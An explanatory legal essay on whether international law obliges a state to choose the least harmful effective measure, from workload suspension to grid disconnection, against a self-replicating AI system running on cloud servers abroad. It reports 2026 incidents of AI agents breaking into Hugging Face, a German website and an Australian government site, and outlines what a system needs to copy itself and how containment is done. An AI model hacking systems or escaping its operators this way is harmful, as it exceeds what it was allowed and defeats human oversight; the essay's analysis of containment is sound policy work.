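# Whether international law requires the least harmful effective means against a migrating AI system

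## The measures that could stop an AI system running on other people's computers

A migrating AI system is one outside its operator's control that can start working copies of itself on other computers. If such a system runs on rented machines abroad and does damage at home, a government has roughly two ways to stop it from a distance. It can have a cloud company halt those particular programs or block their traffic, or it can cut the power or connectivity of a whole building, network or region. The second option usually hurts people who have nothing to do with the system. If international law contains a least-harmful-means duty, the government would have to choose the least harmful of the measures that would be effective.

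In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists several incidents from that year that make the question more than hypothetical. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data; others hijacked a German website; and early versions of Anthropic's Claude hacked several companies during training. So far the parties have been companies, or companies and governments, but van Benthem expects that relations between states may soon be involved.

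### Rented machines, and what a system needs in order to move

A cloud provider rents out shares of servers that it keeps in its own buildings or in space leased from others. One server often runs several customers' programs at once, and software keeps them apart so that each customer seems to have a private machine. A workload is one such program together with its share of processor, memory and storage. Large AI models also need specialised chips, and the largest run across many servers. This is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull".

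To set up a copy elsewhere, the system needs its weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), the program code around the model, and the supporting software that lets the code run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only when all of these are working on the new machines without human supervision. The system also needs hardware, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, and much more of it than smaller models do. The system must gain access to that hardware through a paid account or by breaking in, and it needs enough bandwidth to transfer a file that can run to hundreds of gigabytes. A defender can try to deny the system any of these things, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett,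 Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks at cloud providers.

An agent can also work through other people's machines while its weights stay put. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, directed from a control point that kept relocating itself across public services. Fortune (2026) reported that one base for the attack was a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet; Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe any weights moving. If the model still runs on its developer's servers, the developer can end the episode by shutting it off there, but doing so would not stop a working copy on someone else's hardware.

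### An invented case: states A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, a migrating AI system runs as about 40 workloads in a data centre in state B, the host state. The data centre also serves 4,000 customers, including a hospital group. The system causes harm in state A, the acting state, which wants it stopped. The cloud provider has its headquarters in state C. No government directs the system.

The least harmful option is probably workload suspension, in which the provider halts particular customers' programs, machines or accounts while the rest of the facility keeps running. The provider's engineers identify the 40 workloads and instruct the control software to stop them. They can pause a machine, which preserves its memory and disk for investigators and allows a restart if the suspicion is wrong, or they can delete it. They also need to disable the accounts and cancel the access keys, preferably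 first, because a system that still holds a valid key can order replacement machines faster than anyone can switch them off. The commands take seconds or minutes, but identifying the 40 workloads can take much longer.

A government usually cannot do any of this directly. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says in a commentary on AI agents that the company hosting an agent may have direct technical power to monitor, restrict or stop it that governments lack. So A has to persuade the provider, ask B or C to order the suspension, or break into the provider's control software.

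A routing measure works on the traffic and leaves the programs alone. Every machine on the internet has, or shares, a numerical address, and the routers at the edges of networks exchange lists of the address blocks they can deliver to. A routing measure changes those lists or adds a filter, so that particular addresses can no longer receive or can no longer send. How selective it is depends on where someone applies it:

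- The provider can discard all traffic to and from a single address at the edge of its own network. This is precise unless several customers share the address, as they often do in a cloud.
- A carrier further away can discard the same traffic on its own lines, which leaves other routes open.
- A network can withdraw the address from the worldwide lists. Under the older numbering scheme, most networks ignore entries for blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so the withdrawal normally takes neighbours down too.
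- State A can filter traffic at its own border. It then touches nothing in B, but the system can relay its traffic through a third country.

The blocked program keeps running. It just cannot fetch instructions, attack anyone or copy its weights out, provided the block covers every path.

Workload suspension and routing measures are selective when they affect only the AI system, or almost only the system. Cutting the power or connectivity of a whole facility, network or region is a broad measure. Selective measures require that someone has found the system, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. In their optimistic scenario, investigators trace it to a few data centres, for instance by its internet address. In their pessimistic scenario, the copies are on home computers and may be effectively impossible to find.

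### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a Brown University white paper, gives the fullest account of who could stop such a system. It covers only US authorities and facilities, but its series of escalating responses applies reasonably well to other countries.

| Step | Measure | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer; the firm that deployed the system |
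| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; cancelling credentials | Developer; cloud provider |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government |

Monitoring can run all the time and does bystanders little harm beyond some loss of privacy, but noticing an incident takes time. In the Hugging Face affair, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agent gained administrator rights over several of the company's clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI began cancelling affected credentials on July 19. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day about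 Hugging Face credentials, the company had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two firms had been looking at the same incident. Cancelling a credential is nearly instant and affects only the people who share it, but working out what had happened took days.

A developer can shut down a model very quickly if it runs on the developer's own servers. Axios reported that after the July incident OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Under a proposal by the US congressman Ted Lieu, as the German broadcaster DW described it, an affected AI company would disable or throttle the processes behind a rogue program. The bystanders affected by a shutdown are the model's other users, and there may be very many of them if the developer withdraws the model altogether.

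Shutting down the facility would harm outsiders much more. In the invented case, all 4,000 customers would lose service, including the hospital group. A willing operator could probably shut it down within hours, but compelling an unwilling one would require a court order, which takes time. The damage may also spread beyond the facility's customers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption in data centres can cause failures across other critical systems.

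Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they strain a society's infrastructure. The mildest class, described as localised and targeted, includes measures "up to and including a single facility". The classes suit that purpose, but a lawyer can't use them to judge whether a gentler measure was available, because even a measure in the mildest class can deprive a hospital group of its computers. The next class covers whole cloud regions and networks. Gruetzemacher expects the jump to it from a single data centre to be abrupt, since a system that has spread beyond one building has probably spread to many.

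Compelled network disconnection means ordering the companies that carry a facility's traffic to stop doing so, including the carriers that move data between networks and the exchanges where networks connect. The order takes full effect only when the last company complies, because traffic can still use any path left open. Blocking only the system's addresses might affect a handful of customers, while severing every link to the building leaves all 4,000 customers with machines that run but that nobody can reach.

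The ladder therefore does not rank measures by harm to third parties, nor does it list legally required stages. A narrow version of step 5 does less harm to them than step 4. The table also omits what may be the most attractive option in the invented case, a government order requiring the cloud provider to suspend only the 40 workloads. It includes voluntary action by the provider at step 2, but compulsion only against the network.

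Disconnection from the grid comes last because Colgan and colleagues consider it the least precise and costliest response. It may also be slow, because backup generators can keep data centres running. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Disconnection may also harm the neighbours. When a line failed in Virginia in July 2024, data centres switched from the grid to backup generators to protect their equipment. The sudden surplus of electricity forced the grid operator to cut back power plants to avoid cascading outages across the region, according to a Reuters story excerpted in the newsletter C3. By disconnecting the data centres, A could therefore black out homes in B while the 40 workloads keep running.

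Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined two more drastic options: a shutdown of the global internet and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that disables electronics over a wide area. Both are options for a scenario in which catastrophe is imminent. Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down power and other critical infrastructure on that scale would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

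### The legal vocabulary

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts, recognises two ways of violating it. As van Benthem summarises them in EJIL: Talk!, a state can infringe another state's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or usurp the functions of that state's government.

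Lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty prohibits cyber operations that cause little or no damage. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* reports that some treat sovereignty as a binding rule against virtually any act on another state's territory that breaks local law and lacks consent. Others doubt that such a rule exists for cyber operations. Governments also disagree. France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure abroad unlawful, whatever its effects, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a US legal publication. On that strict view, causing little harm does not by itself make a measure lawful. If A's technicians enter the provider's systems in B without permission and suspend exactly the right 40 workloads, A has violated B's sovereignty, even though the hospital group never notices.

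Consent here means the host state's agreement to a particular act, and it covers only that act. State B might agree to the suspension of the 40 workloads but refuse any interference with the power supply. Neither the provider nor State C can consent on State B's behalf, although State C may be able to order its own company to act.

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and, as Albader (2023) explains in an article on malfunctioning weapons, of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A contractor that cuts the data centre's power on A's orders therefore acts for A. If A only passes on a warning and the provider suspends the workloads under its own terms of service, A has probably done nothing wrongful. Certain circumstances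 can excuse a breach, including necessity, which under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility covers an act that was the "only way" to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

The necessity condition is a separate and wider notion, despite the shared word. Several legal rules include it, and it requires that no gentler adequate measure was available. Applying it means comparing the possible measures with one another, whereas proportionality means comparing the harm the chosen measure does with the injury or danger it responds to. Suppose the system is about to disable A's emergency services and A shuts down the whole data centre. The shutdown may well be proportionate to that danger and still fail the necessity condition if suspending 40 workloads would have worked equally well. If instead the system only sends junk mail and nothing short of a full shutdown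 will stop it, the shutdown meets the necessity condition, but cutting off a hospital group to prevent junk mail is grossly disproportionate.

### Whether anyone has decided the question

As of December 2026, no court decision, treaty or government statement appears to address whether a state must prefer selective measures against a migrating AI system. In the closest real event involving a government, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Department of Health website in June 2026 and reached non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, and Australia began investigating whether the agent had breached other government systems. That dispute was between a government and a foreign company, and the question of shutting down computers in a third country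 did not come up.

Legal writers have addressed related questions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urge international legal efforts to regulate AI. In October 2026, the blog Future of Citizenship raised the question of how international law applies to using force to stop a rogue AI, in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that in July 2025 China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international body for AI. The policy literature on containment mostly leaves out international law. Gruetzemacher notes only in passing that containing an entrenched system will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty.

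Older work on hostile cyber operations is more useful. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The plea of necessity*, present that plea as an overlooked response to such operations, and Lahmann (2023), in *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies*, takes up the doctrinal questions it leaves unresolved. *Scenario 05*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is a standard hypothetical close to this one, in which a victim state fails to get another state's cooperation and enters its networks without consent. But the state whose networks are entered is a suspected offender, and its military turns out to have taken part in some of the attacks. In the invented case, neither B nor the hospital group has attacked anyone.

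## Which rules of international law could impose a duty to choose the gentler measure

International law does not seem to contain a general rule that a state must choose the gentlest measure that works. Such a duty arises, if at all, as a condition of the legal ground on which the state acts, and these grounds differ a good deal. In the invented case, state A might filter traffic at its own border, act inside state B with B's agreement, use force in self-defence, or respond to a wrong by B. If fighting breaks out, the law of armed conflict also applies. Whether it matters legally that A could have suspended just the 40 workloads depends on which of these situations A is in.

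### Acting at home

A state has broad freedom on its own territory. It needs no legal excuse for conduct that breaches no obligation to another state. Lawyers call such conduct retorsion when it is unfriendly but lawful. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of legal experts that drafted the articles on state responsibility, gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. So if A refuses all traffic from the data centre at its own border, it must justify this to B only if it has promised B otherwise.

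The most relevant promises are in the constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Under Article 34, a state may stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency, but it must immediately notify the office that sent the telegram, unless the notice would endanger security. For the same reasons, it may cut off any other private telecommunications without giving notice. The AI system's internet traffic would presumably fall into this second category.

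Article 35 allows a state to take the larger step of suspending the international telecommunication service, "either generally or only for certain relations" or certain kinds of correspondence, provided it immediately notifies the other member states through the ITU's Secretary-General. The article does not give priority to either the broad or the narrow option. A would have the same duty to notify whether it suspended its links with B alone or with the whole world.

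Article 44 of the same treaty requires members to try to limit their use of radio spectrum to "the minimum essential" for a satisfactory service. The articles on stopping traffic contain nothing similar, which suggests that the drafters did not intend a minimum rule there. Article 40 probably does not help the hospital group prevent a suspension either. It requires telecommunication services to give absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life, but priority matters only while a service is running.

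Human rights law is a firmer limit because it protects the people whom A cuts off, and human rights bodies often ask whether a restriction is the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose. A owes that duty to individuals, so it applies even if B does not object.

B has the same freedom. If B's government shuts down the data centre in its territory, the ITU rules give the other 4,000 customers no right to a narrower measure. Any such right would have to come from human rights law, B's own law or some other treaty.

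### Acting with the host state's consent

If B agrees to an operation by A on its territory, the terms of the agreement determine how gentle A must be. Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) protects A only while its act "remains within the limits of that consent".

Consent under Article 20 can limit A more strictly than a least-harmful-means duty. Suppose B agrees only to workload suspension, and the suspension fails. A least-harmful-means duty would let A try the next least harmful measure, but under Article 20, A has to ask B again or find another legal ground. Consent can also be much looser. If B tells A to do whatever it likes with the building, Article 20 does not oblige A to spare the hospital group. An agreement to "all necessary measures" would fall somewhere in between, and A and B could easily disagree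 about whether "necessary" ruled out a power cut when suspension was available.

Consent also protects A only against claims by the state that gave it. If the data centre holds a fourth state's tax records, that state may still have a claim against A despite B's permission.

### Self-defence and the choice of target

Without B's consent, A needs a justification for acting there. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article 51 does not mention gentler means. The limit on self-defence comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about US military activities against that country, the International Court of Justice described a well-established rule that self-defence justifies only measures "proportional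 to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it".

The International Court of Justice (2003) applied that rule in *Oil Platforms*, a dispute between Iran and the United States that arose from the Iran-Iraq War. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 a US warship struck a mine, and four days later US forces attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States said Iran had used the platforms to watch passing ships, coordinate its navy and launch attacks.

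The United States also relied on a treaty between the two countries to claim some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court held that self-defence leaves no room for such discretion, because the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective". It was not satisfied that attacking the platforms had been a necessary response to either incident. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying and attacks on neutral ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The Court found this hard to reconcile with the claim that the attacks were necessary. It also noted that US forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", without having identified it beforehand as an appropriate military target.

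The Court assessed proportionality separately and said that the 1987 attack might have counted as proportionate if it had been necessary. The 1988 attacks were part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, among other things. The Court considered that operation excessive as a response to the mining of one ship, which did not sink and on which nobody died.

*Oil Platforms* doesn't establish a full duty to use the least harmful means. The Court asked why the United States needed to hit these particular targets, but never compared the attacks with a milder option to see whether it would have worked. A would still find the Court's question awkward, because the danger comes from the 40 workloads and A would have to explain why it had to take down the whole data centre. If A had protested to B about the AI system for weeks without mentioning the data centre, a court might draw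 the same inference that the Court drew about the platforms.

### How far last resort goes

The comparison with milder options is clearer in academic work. O'Meara (2025) writes in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that force must be a last resort, or "the only reasonable choice of means". The alternatives include diplomacy, law enforcement, countermeasures without force and purely technical steps. Neither bombs nor forcible cyber operations are necessary if a firewall or a software patch would reliably defeat the attack, or if the victim can stop it by operating inside the attacker's systems without reaching the level of force.

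In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) similarly frames the test as whether any alternative to armed force was reasonably available. The idea is much older than the Charter. Roscini cites Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who allowed war in defence of life only if there was no other way to avoid the danger.

In the invented case, this creates a duty to prefer the selective measure. Suspending the workload would rarely amount to force, whereas destroying the data centre plainly would, and a power cut that kills hospital patients might. If the suspension would stop the system, A may not use force. A also may not use force if B is already dealing with the system effectively, because self-defence on B's territory is then unnecessary, according to O'Meara.

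The last-resort test compares using force with not using it, so it doesn't help a state choose between two forcible measures, such as a missile and a destructive piece of code. Lawyers use proportionality for that choice, which in the law of self-defence means somewhat more than a comparison of harms. In O'Meara's version, a state may use only as much force as it needs to halt or repel the attack, and the overall harm to civilians and other states must not be excessive. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, likewise holds that the scale, scope, duration and intensity of the response must not exceed what is required to end the situation.

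Necessity and proportionality together come close to requiring the least harmful means. But they mostly concern the amount of force used, and the least forceful measure is not always the least harmful. A missile that destroys the one hall where the AI system runs involves more force than code that wipes every server in the building, yet it could leave more of the 4,000 customers with working machines.

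O'Meara adds that a state must aim defensive force at whoever carried out the armed attack, and in principle only at military targets connected with it. A defender must therefore choose weapons that it can aim. O'Meara says a self-replicating computer worm would normally fail this requirement, because it may spread to systems unconnected with the attack. So if A released a self-copying program of its own to hunt down copies of the AI system, and that program amounted to force, self-defence would probably not cover it.

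### Whether an ownerless system can commit an armed attack

All of this assumes that A has suffered an armed attack, which is doubtful for two reasons.

One requirement for an armed attack is gravity. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the most serious uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, according to Stroppa, records agreement among experts that a cyber operation qualifies if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or causes significant physical damage, and that data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services do not qualify. It records disagreement over operations that do great economic harm without causing physical damage. The United States treats any illegal use of force as potentially an armed attack. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly classed any cyber operation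 as an armed attack, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 fall well short of the threshold on nearly any view. A system that disabled A's emergency services and caused deaths might reach it.

The other reason concerns who carried out the attack. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described Article 51 as covering an armed attack "by one state against another". Many lawyers now accept that states may also defend themselves against armed groups that act for no state, as did most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts. Stroppa names six governments that have taken this view for cyberspace: Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. But O'Meara calls the question controversial and unresolved.

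Even the wider view was developed with human attackers in mind. O'Meara's examples of non-state attackers are individual hackers, activist groups, terrorist organisations and corporations. In the invented case nobody directs the AI system, so there may be no attacker in this sense. O'Meara holds that a victim may not respond to a cyberattack with force if it cannot positively identify the attacker, and an attack with no attacker looks like a harder case than one by an unknown attacker.

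A could reply that Article 51 does not say who must commit the armed attack, and that deaths caused by a runaway program are as serious as deaths caused by a terrorist group. It could add that identifying an author serves to avoid hitting the wrong party, and is much less necessary if A knows exactly which 40 workloads are doing the damage. This is a fair argument, but it relies on extending the law twice, first from states to private groups and then from private groups to software that acts for nobody.

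A would also have to justify using force on the territory of B, which has attacked no one. Some states and scholars accept such force when the host state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. France has rejected that doctrine for cyber operations, and O'Meara considers it legally risky to rely on. A government's lawyers would probably advise against basing an operation on self-defence unless the system was killing people or destroying property on a large scale.

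### Countermeasures and reversibility

When one state wrongs another, the injured state may respond with a countermeasure, an act that would normally breach an obligation it owes to the state that wronged it. Countermeasures do not require an armed attack. Stroppa lists 16 governments that accept them in response to cyber operations.

A can take countermeasures only if B has done something wrong. B did not build the AI system or send it anywhere, but it may have breached its duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, which the International Court of Justice recognised in *Corfu Channel* (1949). O'Meara explains that a host state may have to take reasonable steps against hackers on its territory, such as disabling their internet access. The equivalent here would be to order the provider to suspend the 40 workloads. B is probably not at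 fault before it knows about the workloads, and it is not at fault if it acts reasonably once it does. Countermeasures are therefore available mainly when B knows of the danger and does nothing. If A misjudges this, A itself breaks the law, since the International Law Commission stresses that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk.

The purpose of a countermeasure is also a problem, because Article 49 allows a state to take one only to induce the responsible state to comply with its obligations. Cutting power to a major data centre pressures B to comply, while quietly suspending 40 workloads puts almost no pressure on B and does the job that B neglected. A might argue that the suspension achieves the result B was obliged to bring about, but it's odd that the gentlest measure fits this legal ground less well than a harsh one.

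The articles do limit how harsh A can be. Article 50 excludes the use of force and any breach of fundamental human rights obligations. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. This proportionality test does not require comparing the countermeasure with others that A could have taken.

The *Air Services* arbitration of 1978 shows how much room the proportionality requirement leaves states. France had refused to let Pan Am change aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal admitted that it could judge proportionality only very approximately, and it found the US measure not clearly disproportionate. The International Law Commission notes that the measure had a rather more severe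 economic effect than France's original action.

Article 49(3) comes closer to imposing a duty to choose. It requires states to take countermeasures, "as far as possible", in a way that lets them resume the obligations they have suspended. According to the Commission's commentary, a state with a choice between several "lawful and effective countermeasures" should select one that permits this. A duty to use the least harmful means would also govern the choice among effective measures. But under Article 49(3) the choice depends on whether A can return to compliance, not on how much harm A does.

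A measure that is reversible in the legal sense often has reversible effects too, as when A has the 40 workloads paused instead of deleted. But A can also end a one-hour power cut and go back to respecting B's sovereignty, which makes the measure legally reversible even if a patient died during that hour. The Commission accepts that countermeasures may unavoidably cause irreparable damage, although it warns that inflicting such damage on the responsible state could amount to punishment. It also accepts that private companies may lose business or go bankrupt as a side effect.

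According to Stroppa, most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that a state may choose either of two reversible countermeasures, but a few thought it should choose the one least likely to aggravate the dispute. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project, was disproportionate, so it did not need to rule on reversibility.

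Countermeasures law probably limits how much harm A may cause and favours measures that A can undo, but does not oblige A to find the least harmful one. There is some support for a stronger reading. The Commission describes countermeasures in general as a "necessary and proportionate response", and says that a clearly disproportionate measure may turn out not to have been necessary to induce compliance. One could infer a necessity condition from those words, but none of the articles on countermeasures states one. Articles 52 and 53, which deal with procedure and timing, normally require A to call on B to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate before it acts, and require A to stop once B complies.

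### Armed conflict and the Gulf data centres

The clearest duty to choose gentler means is in the law of armed conflict. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. A similar customary rule binds states that have not joined the treaty.

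This law regulates how the parties fight and applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. It does not give A a right to attack anything in B. It applies only in an armed conflict, and a runaway program that acts for no state or armed group would not obviously start one. But A could start one itself. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain was enough to create an international armed conflict with both. If A sent drones against the data centre in B, the same rules would probably bind it.

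Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres led lawyers to ask how these rules apply to shared facilities. On March 1, 2026, drones hit two centres in the Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. Banking and delivery apps stopped working for many people. There was no public evidence that any armed force was using the buildings, and without such use they were civilian objects that Iran could not lawfully attack. Most of the debate is about what would follow if an army had been using some of the servers.

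Just Security describes two positions. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. In their view, the attacker then need not count harm to the civilian servers inside or look for a weapon that would spare them. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must consider those servers, so the attacker would have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if the operation could feasibly disable the military servers.

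Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take the stricter view that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. They cite the *Tallinn Manual* for the view that a cyberattack on an entire, mostly civilian data centre to hit a few military servers is indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon. They doubt that a physical strike can be precise enough unless the military servers are located apart from the civilian ones.

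Under the Red Cross view, the hospital group in B would have much of the protection it needs. It would have some protection even under the American and Israeli view because, according to Just Security, an attacker under either view must take account of foreseeable injury or death from the loss of critical medical services. Inconvenience does not count, and lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function without physical damage does.

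Two limits reduce how much the rule protects B's other customers. The precautions apply only to attacks, and the *Tallinn Manual* defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Cutting the data centre's network links might not meet that definition, even if it affected many customers. The precautions also matter only if the target is a military objective. Forty workloads that help no army do not make the data centre a military objective, so A could not lawfully bomb it, even if A had no gentler option.

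### The grounds compared

The grounds that most clearly impose a duty to choose the gentler measure are thus the ones A is least likely to be able to use. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the rule on precautions requires a war and a military objective. If B has done nothing wrong and withholds its consent, perhaps because it honestly believes that A has identified the wrong programs, A cannot take countermeasures either. A would then have to rely on the plea of necessity in Article 25, which the table includes for comparison.

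| Ground or body of law | Does it contain the duty? | In what words | How strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action at home | Not in the ITU rules; human rights law may supply it | "either generally or only for certain relations" (Article 35) | The ITU rules require only notice of a suspension |
| Consent | Only if the host state makes it a term | "within the limits of that consent" (Article 20) | As strict as the agreement; it can bar a harsher measure even when gentler ones fail |
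| Self-defence | Largely, but it measures force more than harm | "necessary to respond to it" (*Nicaragua*); "the only reasonable choice of means" (O'Meara) | Strict, with no discretion for the acting state |
| Countermeasures | Only in part, as a preference for reversible measures | "as far as possible" (Article 49); "commensurate with the injury suffered" (Article 51) | Moderate; most *Tallinn Manual* experts allow a free choice among reversible measures |
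| Armed conflict | Yes, for attacks on military objectives | "all feasible precautions" | Strict within what is feasible; states disagree about civilian servers in a shared building |
| Plea of necessity | Apparently, on its wording | "only way" (Article 25) | Very strict if read literally |

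## The plea of necessity and the words "only way"

The plea of necessity can excuse a state for breaching an obligation it owes to an entirely innocent state. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contrast it with consent, self-defence and countermeasures, which all depend on what the other state did first.

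Arimatsu and Schmitt imagine hackers attacking a state from a country that is unable to stop them. The country has breached no duty, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it, but the victim may still be able to plead necessity. The same reasoning applies to a migrating AI system that no government directs, because the plea depends on the danger, not on who caused it. State A therefore does not have to show that ownerless software can commit an armed attack.

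One of the precedents also involved no attacker. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, though it stressed that it had tried everything else, and no state protested. The analogy is limited because the tanker was not on another state's territory and did not have 4,000 customers depending on it.

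### The conditions of Article 25

Article 25 says when a state may not plead necessity, and a state must satisfy every condition to escape that bar.

The state must be protecting an essential interest. The International Court of Justice has accepted that such interests go beyond the state's survival, and the International Law Commission says whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a port, which is probably essential to a country that imports its food by sea but perhaps not to one that imports it overland. A government cannot settle whether an interest is essential by labelling something "critical infrastructure". In the invented case, A's emergency services would surely qualify, but a tourism website probably would not.

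The interest must face a grave and imminent peril. A has to establish the peril objectively, so a fear that the system might one day turn to the power grid is not enough. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to materialise. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that the plea must cover harm already under way, since it would be odd if a state could prevent damage but not stop it.

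The act must be the "only way" to protect the interest, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. The Commission explains the second condition as a weighing of interests, in which A's interest must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat it more as a fixed limit, so that the plea fails once A's measure puts an essential interest of B at risk of serious impairment, even if A stands to lose far more.

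Arimatsu and Schmitt count healthcare among every state's essential interests, so if the hospital group runs a large share of B's hospitals, a power cut could fail this condition even if A had no gentler option. Under the Commission's explanation, A's plea might still succeed if the system was about to kill many more people. The text of Article 25 fits the ceiling better, because it makes no exception for a state with more at stake.

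A state also cannot plead necessity if the obligation in question excludes that plea, or if the state contributed to the situation of necessity. Under Article 26, necessity never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on aggression and torture.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still compensate for material loss. The Commission's reason is that the state could otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one. If A might have to pay for a day's outage at a large data centre, it has a financial reason to prefer workload suspension, however "only way" is interpreted.

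In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, Sloane questions whether Article 25 reflects customary law. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declared that it did, citing only the Commission's draft. The Commission then relied on the Court's judgment, and in 2004 the Court applied the final version without further analysis. Sloane finds this circularity troubling. If the criticism is right, the exact words "only way" carry less authority than lawyers usually give them, and A cannot be fully confident that the excuse exists. Still, a court hearing A's case would almost certainly start from Article 25, as courts and tribunals have done so far.

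### What the Commission and the Court made of "only way"

The Commission excludes the plea if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". It also reads "way" to include cooperation with other states or through international organisations, so a state must consider more than what it could do alone.

The phrase "only way" in Article 25 looks deliberately strict, because it lacks the word "reasonable". Article 24, which excuses officials who break a rule to save lives in their care, applies only if they had "no other reasonable way". The Commission explains that it wanted to give those officials some flexibility.

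The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, despite a 1977 treaty, arguing that the environmental danger left it no choice. The Court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest but found the dangers neither sufficiently established nor imminent.

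In paragraph 55 the Court added that, even if the risks were real, Hungary had other ways to respond. It could, for example, have regularly discharged gravel into the river below the dam, or treated river water to supply Budapest. The Court acknowledged that such measures would have cost more but did not think this decisive. It later noted that negotiations then under way might have changed the project. These options were different ways of dealing with the same danger, not milder forms of abandoning the dams, and Hungary could have pursued them without breaking the treaty.

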